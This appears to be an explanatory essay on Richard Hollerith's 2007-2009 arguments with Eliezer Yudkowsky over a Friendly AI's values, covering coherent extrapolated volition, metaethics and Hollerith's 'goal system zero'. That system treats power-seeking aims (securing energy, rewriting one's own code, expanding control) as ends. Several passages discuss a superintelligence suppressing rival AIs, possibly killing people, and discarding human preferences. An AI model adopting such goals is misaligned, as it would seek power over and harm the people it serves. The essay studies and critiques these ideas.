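# Richard Hollerith's arguments with Eliezer Yudkowsky over the values of a Friendly AI

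## Yudkowsky's plan to take a Friendly AI's values from humanity

Between about 2007 and 2009, Richard Hollerith, a regular commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its two main authors, over what goals a superintelligent AI should have. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose builders have made its goals reliably good, and he planned to draw its values from humanity. Hollerith thought that human happiness and human preferences were the wrong basis for good goals, and that only lasting effects on reality matter in the end.

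### The two writers and the surviving comments

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) and described him in it as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI. He has since reached a much wider public. The encyclopaedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

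Hollerith's side of the argument survives mainly in blog comments. He had been reading Yudkowsky since at least 2001, when he adopted Yudkowsky's advice to persuade others by finding out which thoughts actually moved him and then explaining those. He reported that this worked even for his "outre moral beliefs". He described himself as among the most persistent critics of Yudkowsky's plans and moral positions, though he once remarked that it was refreshing to agree completely with something Yudkowsky had written on morality.

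Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its primary authors. According to the EA Forum's entry, Yudkowsky founded the community blog LessWrong in March 2009 and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material. Readers' comments were moved along with the posts. LessWrong now keeps a running list of comments for each account, and Hollerith has several such lists: *All of Richard_Hollerith2's Comments + Replies*, *All of rhollerith's Comments + Replies* and the comments of rhollerith dot com. The lists truncate long comments and often omit the remark that a comment answers, so some of Yudkowsky's replies are known only because Hollerith quoted them. Moderators removed three of Hollerith's comments under Hanson's posts but, according to Hollerith, none under Yudkowsky's.

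### Why so much hung on the choice

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a bare list of positions, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and repeatedly, and that its abilities would then shoot up to near the limits of its hardware. He expected this to be fast by human standards, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years. An AI that researchers had built on shallow insight would modify itself haphazardly, and its values might drift. Eventually it would become capable enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its goals, and its values at that point, whatever they were, would be fixed forever. Yudkowsky regarded this as the default case. A Friendly AI would need a guarantee from the start that its goals would last through a billion successive self-modifications.

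Hollerith accepted much of this picture. He told another commenter that a superintelligence endorsed by either him or Yudkowsky would probably set out to prevent any other AI from reaching the same level, and that taking away would-be rivals' access to unsupervised computers would be enough. He allowed that it might have to kill a few people, but thought it very unlikely to kill millions. If it succeeded, whoever chose the first superintelligence's values would have chosen them for everybody, and nobody could try again with different ones.

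Hollerith was, if anything, more nervous about publicity than Yudkowsky. When someone suggested that a person who never tries to code a general AI avoids failure but also forgoes success, Hollerith called such talk highly irresponsible. He thought "noodling around" with designs for general AI was the most likely cause of the extinction of Earth-originating intelligence. He wanted less advertising for the idea of self-improving AI, and thought the movement around it already had too much traction.

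### Terminal and instrumental values

Yudkowsky had set out the vocabulary for the dispute in November 2007, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because it leads to something else that he or she wants. English blurs the two, since "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb, so Yudkowsky turned to a simple model of decision. The model has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility U for each outcome, and a probability P for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action A is then

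EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all outcomes O. The decider picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3, so the decider gives it. The utility function does not include the drug, which has value only because it raises her chance of living. If the decider came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the drug would lose that value, but the utilities would not change.

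Yudkowsky warned against treating instrumental values as ends in themselves. Someone who wants chocolate may open a car door to drive to the shop, but doesn't value opening car doors for its own sake. The warning has some bearing on Hollerith's "goal system zero", an ethics that treats the aims useful for almost any goal as ends. Yudkowsky also used the distinction between instrumental values and terminal values, the things people value for their own sake, to sort moral arguments. Two people who disagree about gun control may both want less crime and differ only about what a ban would do, in which case evidence can help. Facts about consequences can't by themselves settle a disagreement over terminal values, and much of the argument between Hollerith and Yudkowsky was of this kind.

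### Many values, none of them the master

In the same month, Yudkowsky rejected happiness as the value to put into an AI. He told a story about the futurist Greg Stock, who had said to him that pills would one day supply the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take such pills. He wanted the discovery to be real and somebody to enjoy it, and neither was enough without the other. It would also disturb him if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out.

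Yudkowsky granted that happiness figures in most of what people choose, but argued that reducing all value to happiness requires showing the much stronger claim that it is the only consequence anybody cares about for its own sake. His own terminal values included art, science, love, freedom and friendship, and he saw no need to reduce them to a single value. However, everything he valued involved people and their experiences at some point, a limit Hollerith rejected. Yudkowsky saw no value, for example, in beautiful pictures playing on a screen in a closed room that nobody ever enters.

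### Coherent extrapolated volition

If human values are that numerous, a programmer who tries to list them will leave most of them out. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrated this with a utility function of 245 components, one for each of a person's drives. If programmers somehow copied the first ten into a machine, it would ignore the other 235 completely, and might, for instance, keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. He thought even this was too optimistic, and that an AI that learned from pictures of smiling people would more likely cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

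Yudkowsky also called the programmers of a Friendly AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else in choosing its values. To test this idea, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were technically brilliant and sincerely afraid of ruining the future, and asked what advice he could give them that he would also be willing to follow. It would be useless for him to tell them to build in his own morality, or for them to tell him to build in the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present self, to ask what it would want if it were wiser, and to include everyone in the world in that question.

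Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree. It distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He has decided on A, but his volition is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would model people's minds and take this kind of correction much further. It would work out what people would want with more knowledge and more time to think. It would also allow for the people they wish they were, so a man who hates his neighbour but wishes to be free of hatred would not count as wanting the neighbour dead. And it would model people growing up together and influencing one another, since nobody forms values in isolation.

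The AI would then look for agreement, allowing for three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability in what someone would come to want, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard the result would be to explain to the present person. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. The 2004 rules also favour vetoes over commands. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill anyone's life with them. Where extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young Friendly AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

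Yudkowsky intended all this only as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main task is to determine what procedure humanity would like instead. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution, or something unlike either. For the same reason, he declined to begin by granting each person a separate wish. He argued that a collective procedure can become an individual one by vote, but an individual one cannot change the rules by which everyone's wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would last forever.

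Yudkowsky acknowledged an obvious weakness in the plan. If only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about fairness even after extrapolation, the rest might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He called this a real possibility but refused to rule it out in the starting code, because he thought a programmer who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. The most he would permit was an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson raised a related objection, that a love for the result of some fair process is still one's own love, and many people would treat its imposition as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a man who splits a pie into equal shares is not on a moral level with one who grabs it all, even though both act on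 their values. This reply addresses the charge of selfishness better than the worry about imposition.

Yudkowsky declared parts of the 2004 paper obsolete two days after writing them, and said he might scrap the whole idea within a year. But he kept its core, and in late 2008 he was still referring readers to the paper and insisting that the programmers do not impose their personal values on the AI.

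### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky spent much of the summer of 2008 writing a series of posts on metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. In them he resisted the natural conclusion that by "right" he meant whatever people would want after enough thought, and other conclusions like it. According to LessWrong's introduction to metaethics, he worried that the series had failed to get its central point across.

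The posts grew partly out of Yudkowsky's earlier mistakes. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalled being convinced in 1999 that he knew nothing about morality. He thought morality might require wiping out humanity, and that resisting would then be wrong. The goal system he had designed in 1997 fitted that outlook. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he concluded that this system would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He had missed that a powerful optimiser steers the future wherever its utility function points, so it will not pursue human values unless someone puts them in.

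*The Meaning of Right*, from July 2008, begins with a child on a railway track. One should press a button because it pulls a string, which flips a switch, which saves the child's life. Nothing further in the chain explains why the child should live. Yudkowsky proposed that "right" stands for an enormous calculation that people carry out without being able to write it down. It covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice has been served, and much more. It also includes the arguments that would change people's minds if they heard them, so their present opinions can be wrong.

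The calculation takes a situation, not a person, as its input. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a pill that would make him want to kill people. If "right" meant "what the speaker wants", swallowing the pill would make killing right for him. On his account, killing would still be wrong, but morality would no longer control him. He compared moral judgement to the way a mind might automatically tag every group of objects with its remainder on division by five, so that seventeen apples would look "two-ish". The tag exists only in the mind, but the remainder is two, and it would still be two if the mind were damaged and began to see three.

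A companion fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), is about aliens who care about gathering pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which is always a prime number. Yudkowsky later used these Pebblesorters to explain his view of disagreement between species. To them, dividing a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is the most important thing in the world. In his view, they are asking what is "p-right" and answering correctly, so they are not mistaken about what is right, which is a different question. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree on every fact, including that sorting pebbles is p-right and not right, and still act differently. In *No License To Be Human*, posted on 20 August 2008, he warned against taking this to mean that whatever humans want is right. Changing human beings would not change what is right, he argued, any more than the pill would.

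Several readers thought this was relativism under another name. One pointed out that a Pebblesorter could write the same essay with the terms swapped. Yudkowsky had all but said so himself, but he denied that the symmetry gives humans any reason to start sorting pebbles or to call saving a child arbitrary.

The theory also explains that CEV consults people because the standard for what is right can be found only in human minds, not because their wanting something makes it right. Yudkowsky had told a worried questioner in 2004 that a Friendly AI has to ask people about inalienable rights because it can find the perception of such rights nowhere else. It follows that a paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, might not be persuaded by any argument. Yudkowsky was more hopeful about humans, and doubted that many of their present disagreements,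 even those that seemed to be about values, were impossible to resolve.

Hollerith had followed Yudkowsky's work for years and still disagreed with him about values. The 2004 paper offered an answer to critics who believed they had found the true morality: if some chain of moral reasoning is so evident that any open-minded person must accept it, extrapolation will arrive at it too. Yudkowsky did not expect that to happen. The paper's answer also doesn't help someone who thinks the true morality might be one that most humans would never come to want, however long they reflected.

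## Hollerith's alternative: value only lasting effects on reality

Hollerith had a candidate for such a morality, which he called goal system zero. He based it on an observation Yudkowsky could accept, that sufficiently capable agents with very different goals will start by doing much the same things.

### Goal system zero

A reader named Robin Powell had asked Hollerith about the system. Writing as Richard_Hollerith2, he explained it by comparing two agents. One wants the agents in its region of space and time to have as many novel experiences as possible, and the other wants that region to contain as many gold atoms as possible. Hollerith argued that both would begin with the same priorities, though circumstances would decide which came first:

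1. Secure a supply of electricity and whatever else the agent needs to keep functioning.
2. Get control over its own intelligence, which probably means learning to rewrite its own source code reliably.
3. Look for other optimising processes nearby, find out how far their goals clash with its own, judge how well they could compete, and negotiate where possible so that they do not all end up worse off.
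4. Check the model of reality it started with, then extend it. Do the known laws of physics hold in extreme gravity? Are the fundamental constants the same ten billion light years away?

These are the common instrumental values, aims useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro drew up a similar list, called "basic AI drives". His list also included protecting the agent's own goals, which Hollerith's left out.

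Hollerith then argued that "everyone should pursue those common instrumental values as an end in themselves". The gold-seeking agent gathers energy so that it can eventually make gold, but an agent with goal system zero has no such later stage and keeps strengthening its position and improving its knowledge for as long as it can. A reader of Yudkowsky's blog copied a two-part summary of the system from a website. The first part was to make the process that pursues the goal more secure, probably by sending machines from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and by building the means for vast computations. The second was to refine that process's model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology.

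Hollerith's more exact wording is that people should maximise the ability of the space, time, matter and energy under their control to supply itself with what it needs, to control its own intelligence, and so on down the list. Because each person applies the rule to the region they control, two followers of the system could both want the same star, and the rule as stated doesn't settle who should have it. It also doesn't specify how to weigh, for example, energy against knowledge of physics. Hollerith had some evidence that other people could understand the idea, because Michael Vassar, another participant in these discussions, had restated it correctly in his own words while probably disagreeing with it.

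Hollerith adopted the system in 1992 and said that doing so helped him resolve an emotional problem, which he did not describe. Another commenter remarked that a person with an open-ended idea of what is worth doing cannot fail, only win to a greater or lesser degree, and Hollerith later recognised this as part of the system's appeal. While he held to the system, he valued his own life only for its usefulness to that system.

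Hollerith credited an author named Garcia, who had spent thirty years discussing this ethical system with anyone who seemed sincere about it and had learned many of the ways people go wrong when they think about it. Most people who professed loyalty to the system seemed superficial to Hollerith, but he considered Garcia's commitment strong and deep. He also apologised for not having warned readers about the "eccentric scientific opinions" in Garcia's book.

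Hollerith gave neither a first name nor a title, but he probably meant John David Garcia. In *The Moral Society*, Garcia described evolution as the key to human survival and set out to show that ethical action is the only end. He offered the book as a plan of action, to be judged like a scientific theory by how well it works. In *The Ethical State*, he called his position the Evolutionary Ethic and derived a political system from it. His ethic clearly resembles goal system zero, since both make an open-ended activity the goal instead of happiness. But Garcia also thought that the Ten Commandments and the teachings of Jesus were implicit in his ethic, and Hollerith's list includes nothing of that kind.

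### Effects that last

Hollerith's other main claim was that value depends on the state in which reality "ends up" and has nothing to do with anyone's subjective experiences. Yudkowsky had written that, if all went well, the question of what is fun would determine the shape of a billion galaxies. Hollerith, who regarded squandering potential as the greatest evil, replied that devoting the galaxies to fun would squander them just as much as devoting them to experiments in pain and abasement.

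Hollerith thought that a person having fun today is probably more useful than a person in pain, although he admitted that he understood the connection poorly. Human experiences therefore matter as information about how effective people will be. Once engineered intelligences had replaced human beings, even this reason would disappear, because their makers would have proofs that the source code was correct and would not need to ask what the machines felt.

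"Permanent effect" was Hollerith's shorthand. When he was being careful he used the language of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who represents causation by arrows between variables. In that language, Hollerith cared only about terminal effects, meaning effects that are not themselves causes. Suppose that an action A causes B, that B causes C, and that C causes nothing further:

A → B → C

B is an effect of A but also a cause of C, so it is not terminal. All the value is in C, and B matters only through its influence on C. Suppose B is a research programme and C is a discovery with a value of 1. If a happy team has a 0.6 chance of producing C and a miserable team has a 0.7 chance, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.7, so the system chooses the miserable team. No amount of happiness at B can make up the difference. If both chances were 0.6, the system would be indifferent between the two teams.

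If the chain continues forever, with C causing D, D causing E, and so on, then every effect is also a cause, so none is terminal and the system has nothing to value. This is a serious difficulty because anything that persists is plausibly such a chain. A mountain exists in the next second largely because of its state in this one. A civilisation that lasted forever would never produce a terminal effect, but a dying person's last thought would be one if it left no trace. The careful definition can therefore exclude things that last while including a fleeting experience.

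Hollerith warned that people would misunderstand the definition without a fuller account of Pearl's framework. The framework does allow a modeller to stop at a chosen variable, but then C comes last only because the modeller stopped there. Hollerith's phrase about where reality ends up suggests a better fix, which is to value whatever state the chain eventually settles into. That would work if the universe settles down, but not if it alternates forever between two states.

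The two halves of Hollerith's ethics are also in some tension. Agents want a reliable supply of electricity for what it causes, so it cannot be an end in itself if only terminal effects have value. Hollerith said that the common instrumental values merely gave him the shortest explanation of goal system zero that he knew. Perhaps he meant the list as a guide for agents who care how reality ends up and must stay capable of influencing it. If so, the items on the list are means again, and the system still needs an account of which final states are better.

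### Turning means into ends

The ordinary objection to treating means as ends is that it counts the same value twice. Suppose an agent wants only gold. One plan uses all its energy and makes 100 atoms of gold. Another makes 90 atoms and leaves ten units of energy that nobody will ever use. The agent should choose the first plan. But if it also gives each unit of stored energy a value of 2, the second plan scores 90 + 20 = 110 against the first plan's 100, and the agent gives up ten atoms of gold to keep energy it wanted only for making gold. Yudkowsky made the same point with his penicillin example and condensed it in *Lost Purposes* to "no expected utility without utility".

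Hollerith can avoid the charge of double counting, since gold has no value of its own in his system. But he then has to explain why anyone should value stored energy.

A commenter named Carl made a different argument, known only from the line that Hollerith quoted: "Avoiding transformation into Goal System Zero is a nearly universal instrumental value". Presumably, an agent that wants gold will protect that goal because it can foresee making less gold if it comes to want something else. Protecting one's present goal is the item on Omohundro's list that is missing from Hollerith's. If the things nearly every agent would pursue are to become ends, then avoiding Hollerith's ethics seems to be one of them.

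Hollerith replied that the same is true of Yudkowsky's CEV and of almost every other goal system. He thought an agent's goals were more likely to turn into goal system zero than into CEV, though the chance of either was extremely small in any well-engineered intelligence. He also asked whether Carl would treat the fragility of Yudkowsky's values as a reason to be loyal to them. Preserving fragile things is often useful, but Hollerith doubted this was true of goals. Even if it were, he would need a reason to treat usefulness as evidence of intrinsic value.

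Hollerith applied the same standard to himself, writing that the great usefulness of goal system zero was no good reason to value it intrinsically. He said he had left out what most convinced him because Powell had not asked for it. This is a sound answer to Carl, but it also means that the list of shared priorities, which takes up most of Hollerith's explanation, does nothing to justify the system. Part of his case rested instead on an appeal to simplicity.

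Carl relied on the premise that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper later accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that it does not. If the paper is right, an agent that drifted into goal system zero was not necessarily irrational. That would weaken Carl's objection, but Hollerith would still need to give a reason for adopting the system.

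### "Invisible Frameworks"

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer to this kind of ethics in "Invisible Frameworks", a reply to a commenter called Roko rather than to Hollerith. Roko had proposed "universal instrumental values", according to which people should adopt as ends whatever most agents would pursue as means. Roko thought this more objective than Yudkowsky's morality. Yudkowsky posted the reply on 22 August 2008, according to LessWrong's *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*.

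Yudkowsky began by denying that any action is strictly universal. For any button, there is a possible mind whose only goal is not to press it. Given some way of weighting all possible minds, one could probably find buttons that most of them would press, such as one that supplied free energy. But an agent that only pressed such buttons would keep acting without the goals that made those actions useful. It would drive a car around with no destination, because travel is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had overlooked such cases because he had proposed only values that appeal to people, such as creativity, and had no fixed procedure for ruling out the others.

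A reader named Marcello offered a harsher example. Destroying every agent with different goals would also seem useful for most goals, and nobody thinks that this makes it right. Another reader answered that wiping out rivals usually takes too many resources to be worthwhile. Even if so, this makes the wrongness of killing depend on the resources it takes. Hollerith's list tells agents to negotiate, but only "when possible" and only to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. He responded to "Invisible Frameworks" with two posts on his own blog, one of them about how goal system zero would treat its rivals, and remarked that he had been thinking about such systems for longer than Roko.

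Yudkowsky also argued that Roko's proposal has no special claim to objectivity. Once the weighting is fixed, there is a definite answer to how many agents pursue a thing, but there is also a definite answer to how much health there is in a given place, if health is precisely defined. Roko's proposal adds the assumption that a thing's popularity among agents is a reason to want it for its own sake, which motivates Roko but not a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky concluded that people who change their morals always do so within a framework they already have, whether or not they notice it.

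Roko eventually accepted most of this. He agreed that finding universality attractive is itself a preference that a person can reject, and he recommended CEV for a real AI. He thought one might still rescue a notion of "objectively canonical" values, but he asked who cared, adding that Hollerith apparently still did.

The part of the argument about objectivity mostly doesn't apply to Hollerith, at least as he stated his position to Carl, since he did not claim that the values were good because most agents would pursue them. The comparison to a car without a destination is harder to dismiss. Under goal system zero, agents should secure energy and improve themselves, but they have nothing to use the energy for unless the claim about lasting effects supplies a purpose.

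Hollerith made the problem worse in a comment on Yudkowsky's Babyeater story, where he warned against promoting to a terminal value something that "should have stayed an instrumental value". He called this mistake adding a false terminal value. His own list looks like a clear case of it, so the warning counts against his system unless he can give a reason for the system that does not depend on the usefulness of the items on the list. He could reply that the warning is meant for people who already have the right ends and then add others, but he would still need a test that separates false terminal values from true ones.

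### The objection from timeless physics

In a 2009 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter called dclayh asked Hollerith why he cared only about permanent effects. Dclayh recalled Yudkowsky pointing out that everything that happens is permanent, since it occupies a volume of four-dimensional spacetime. Yudkowsky had raised this in comments on Overcoming Bias, and Hollerith offered to send the links to anyone who wrote to him with a reason for wanting them. The original comments have not been found, so the objection is known only from dclayh's summary and Hollerith's description.

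According to Hollerith, Yudkowsky had relied on the work of the physicist Julian Barbour. In *Timeless Physics* (2008), Yudkowsky drew heavily on Barbour's book *The End of Time*, while warning that no experiment had proved its central idea, that the basic equations of physics need no time variable. On this view, the possible arrangements of the universe all exist, and what people call the passage of time is a relation among them. If so, a moment of pleasure never stops existing and is no less permanent than a mountain.

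Hollerith answered that a system of values is a definition, which could fail by contradicting itself, by not applying to the real world, or by meaning something other than he supposed. He saw no "non-flimsy" argument from Yudkowsky that his system failed in any of these ways. He argued that one can still distinguish time from the other dimensions in general relativity, because the theory treats it quite differently. If necessary, he could define his values in terms of cause and effect instead of time.

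Hollerith has the stronger argument here. An effect that causes nothing further differs from one that does, even in a universe where both exist timelessly. Yudkowsky wanted to keep cause and effect after removing time, and tried to recover the direction of causation from statistical patterns. Roughly, once an observer knows the causes of two events, learning about one event should reveal nothing more about the other. This does not generally hold if the observer knows their effects instead.

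Hollerith's readers objected to the test. One imagined buying two windows of equal mass, which vandals then smash. The mass of the broken glass reveals the mass of each window exactly, whereas the buyer's bank balances do not, so the test points from the broken glass back to the purchase. Another reader called this cheating, because the two masses can never differ. In a passage quoted from his own book, Pearl suggests that the agreement between the direction of time and the direction of causation may be "a byproduct of the human choice of linguistic primitives". If so, which effects come last depends partly on how people choose to describe the world, and this threatens Hollerith's definition more than the absence of time does.

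### A universe that runs down

In May 2009 several LessWrong commenters asked what would happen to Hollerith's values if nothing lasts. The discussion grew out of a choice posed by Richard Kennaway, in which one option was a day of unimaginably intense pain. Posting as rhollerith, Hollerith chose the pain without hesitation. He wrote that there is no counter somewhere that goes up with every good experience and down with every bad one. He would choose the pain even over a speck of dust in his eye, because the speck might harm his sight.

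The commenter MBlume replied that, as far as anyone knows, the universe will run down and all our struggling will come to nothing. If nothing temporary can matter, every utility in such a universe is zero. Hollerith essentially agreed, and thought it more likely than not that our spacetime can support life for only a finite period. But he thought there might be another compartment of reality where life can go on indefinitely. If he influenced someone who influenced someone who communicated with that compartment, his efforts would not come to nothing. If no permanent effect were possible, he would have no preference about what happened.

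The first part of this answer works. Let p be the probability that lasting effects are possible, and V(A) the expected value of an action A if they are. The value of the action is then

p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A).

However small p is, it multiplies the value of every action equally, so their ranking doesn't change. MBlume's conclusion follows only if p is exactly zero. But by this reasoning, Hollerith's choices may depend entirely on a part of reality he knows nothing about. He cannot tell whether a given message to the other compartment would do good or harm there.

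Kennaway pressed the remaining case with a story about the comic-strip villain Ming the Merciless, whose scientists have established that everything will pass away. He asked whether Hollerith would really not care if Ming released him or handed him to the torturers. Hollerith said he was not completely indifferent to torture. Since he could have no permanent effect in this story, he would try to persuade Ming to let him go. But he would always choose a good permanent effect over avoiding torture if he could.

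Anna Salamon, another commenter, asked what Hollerith meant by a preference. She suggested a felt desire, whatever an observer would use to predict his behaviour, principles that he called right, or principles that part of him tried to make the rest of him follow. She guessed that he meant only the principles. Hollerith disagreed, saying that his stated values were extremely useful for predicting what he did, because the part of him loyal to them was very good at making the rest obey.

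Salamon then asked him to imagine a completely convincing proof that he could have no permanent effect and that the entire multiverse would end. She doubted that he would start behaving like an inanimate object. He might eat breakfast or take up a new trade, and an observer could still make sense of his actions by asking what he was aiming at. Hollerith took back his statement that he would have no preferences. He said he had not thought seriously about what his aims would be in that case, and it did not bother him that he couldn't predict them.

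The concession changes little in practice, because permanent effects can still always come first, with ordinary wishes, such as the wish to avoid pain, mattering only when no permanent effect is at stake. But it complicates the theory. If those wishes can still guide Hollerith when nothing lasting is possible, he either values something temporary for its own sake or acts on desires that his theory does not count as values, and he did not say which.

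Hollerith was also unwilling to tell dclayh why anyone else should share his values. He had once tried to win people over, but found that this led him to hijack conversations on Overcoming Bias. Now he only explained his values. He advised dclayh to attribute their disagreement to the internet, which lets people with very different values be heard, and mentioned the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as another example.

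## The argument over whether human preferences are the right source

Hollerith tried to win other people over to his values before he settled for explaining them. In January 2008 he joined a long argument under Yudkowsky's post *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008). Readers were debating whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Hollerith thought both sides were measuring the wrong thing. He wrote that he didn't know the meaning of life but could rule out some answers. He was highly certain that it was not to maximise the number of paperclips in his vicinity, and he believed that it had nothing to do with human pleasure, pain or preferences. He valued human civilisation as the most powerful known means of carrying out plans. He was horrified that Yudkowsky seemed to be planning "to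 put humanism at the center of the intelligence explosion". By humanism he meant the idea that humankind is the measure of all things.

This view also changed how Hollerith compared ordinary harms. A commenter called Doug hoped that everyone could at least agree that the badness of a pain depends on how many people feel it, how intense it is and how long it lasts. Hollerith disagreed, saying that if Bob is much more useful than Charlie to whatever the real meaning of life is, then hurting Bob is worse, even if the pain is identical. He credited the belief in human equality with four centuries of benefits, such as reducing the waste of talent when a few families owned everything, but he expected it to lead people badly astray once they shared the planet with general AIs.

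### The rock and the paperclips

Yudkowsky's post was a reply to a reader, Paul Gowder, who had pointed out that utilitarianism rests on intuitions. Yudkowsky accepted this, but he used "intuition" broadly enough to cover reactions to particular cases, general principles, and even the rule of logic that lets someone conclude B from "A" and "if A then B". He described morality as the project of bringing all of these into order. He argued that someone who deleted every intuition, hoping to become a perfectly impartial philosopher, would end up as a rock.

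Mitchell Porter, another commenter, made a similar argument to Hollerith directly. (The archived thread omits the name above this reply, but Hollerith's answer addresses Porter.) Porter argued that a humanism whose intuitions had been put in order need not centre on humans, and he gave Hollerith as an example of a human who had arrived at such values. But if Hollerith had thrown out every human preference before he began, Porter said, he could not even have rejected paperclip maximisation.

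Hollerith conceded that nobody knows a method of moral perception that does not rely on the human mind. He denied that this refuted him, and up to a point he was right, since astronomers rely on human eyes to study things other than eyes. However, the comparison helps him only if moral judgement is about something outside human minds, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky argued in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* that a person who questions everything still does so with his or her present brain. Even handing the decision to a computer program would be that person's own decision to trust it. Porter's point about paperclips is harder for Hollerith to answer. Hollerith was highly certain that paperclips were not the meaning of life, and that certainty must have come from somewhere in him.

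Porter also objected to the advice on Hollerith's website that people should concentrate on the possible futures that depend most on their own decisions. Porter thought this amounted to telling people to seek power without saying what the power was for. Hollerith answered that it was for finding and then achieving a goal greater than ourselves. The goal should follow from the principles of rationality and correct knowledge of reality. He did not know what the goal was, and could only hope that someone would recognise it.

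This answer gives goal system zero an ultimate purpose that it otherwise lacks. Agents would gather energy and study physics because they had not yet found out what to do with the universe. But the plan then depends on an agent recognising the right goal. A human would have to judge it by human standards, and a machine would need standards that someone had given it.

### Two objections to CEV

In the same thread, Hollerith made two objections to Yudkowsky's CEV. The plan gives everyone's opinion some weight, and Hollerith believed that most people care mainly or only about happiness. He feared that the result would be devoted to happiness and would interfere with his own plans for a lasting effect on reality. He also pointed out that anyone who turns CEV into a computer program will have to settle many ambiguities. Yudkowsky, whose values were plainly humanist, had the most influence over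 those choices.

Answering the first objection, Porter said that CEV was not designed as a democracy. As Porter understood it, the AI would work out an ideal moral agent from the traits that all human minds share, leaving out individual quirks. That did not reassure Hollerith, who believed that his main value to the universe came from the ways his mind differed from others. He also suspected that many of the shared traits were a hindrance in a world so unlike the one they evolved in.

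Porter's description is also hard to reconcile with the 2004 paper, whose proposal does weigh individual people's wishes, by strength and clarity as well as number. Hollerith was therefore right that other people's wishes could outweigh his, although not by number alone. He acknowledged that he had no valid moral claim on Yudkowsky's time or resources, but objected that Yudkowsky's superintelligence would stop him from pursuing his own goal. A superintelligence with Hollerith's values would likewise stop nearly everyone else from pursuing theirs.

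I think the second objection is better because it would hold even if CEV were the right idea. Porter did not answer it in the thread before taking the discussion to email. Yudkowsky replied to other people under the post, but the surviving thread contains no reply from him to Hollerith.

### The argument from simplicity

Hollerith's best-developed reason for distrusting human values was that there are too many of them. In a December 2008 comment, he invited readers to apply Occam's razor, the rule that a simpler system of beliefs is better if all else is equal, to beliefs about what should be as well as what is. Posting as Richard_Hollerith2, he had also said that nothing could count as evidence for or against a normative belief. He concluded that an agent's system of values should not grow more complicated as the agent learns about the world, although its picture of the world should.

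The argument is easier to assess with the razor written out. Yudkowsky's *Occam's Razor* treats it as a rule about evidence: the more complex an explanation is, the more evidence people need just to single it out. In one common version, each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its starting probability. Suppose that H takes ten bits more to state than its rival G. The odds of H against G then start at 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024. If someone makes an observation that is 4,096 times as likely under H as under G, the odds become

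(1 / 1,024) × 4,096 = 4,

and H is now four times as probable as G. But if no observation could ever favour either one, the odds would stay at 1 to 1,024 forever. If values obey the same rule, Hollerith's conclusion follows, since nobody who adds a new ultimate end can ever make up for the added complexity.

It is doubtful that the odds in the example apply to values. They are odds of being true, and Hollerith told another commenter that a system of values is a definition. Definitions can be clumsy or useless, but they aren't probable or improbable. The usual defences of the razor don't apply to values either. A page of notes also called *Occam's Razor* favours Kevin Kelly's idea that people who stick to the simplest theory that fits the evidence reach the truth faster. If there is no evidence about ends, Kelly's idea gives no reason to prefer simple ones. In the January thread, Hollerith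 defended the razor as necessary for effectiveness, because nobody knows how to be rational without it. But people can only be effective at achieving some end, so effectiveness is no guide to which end to have.

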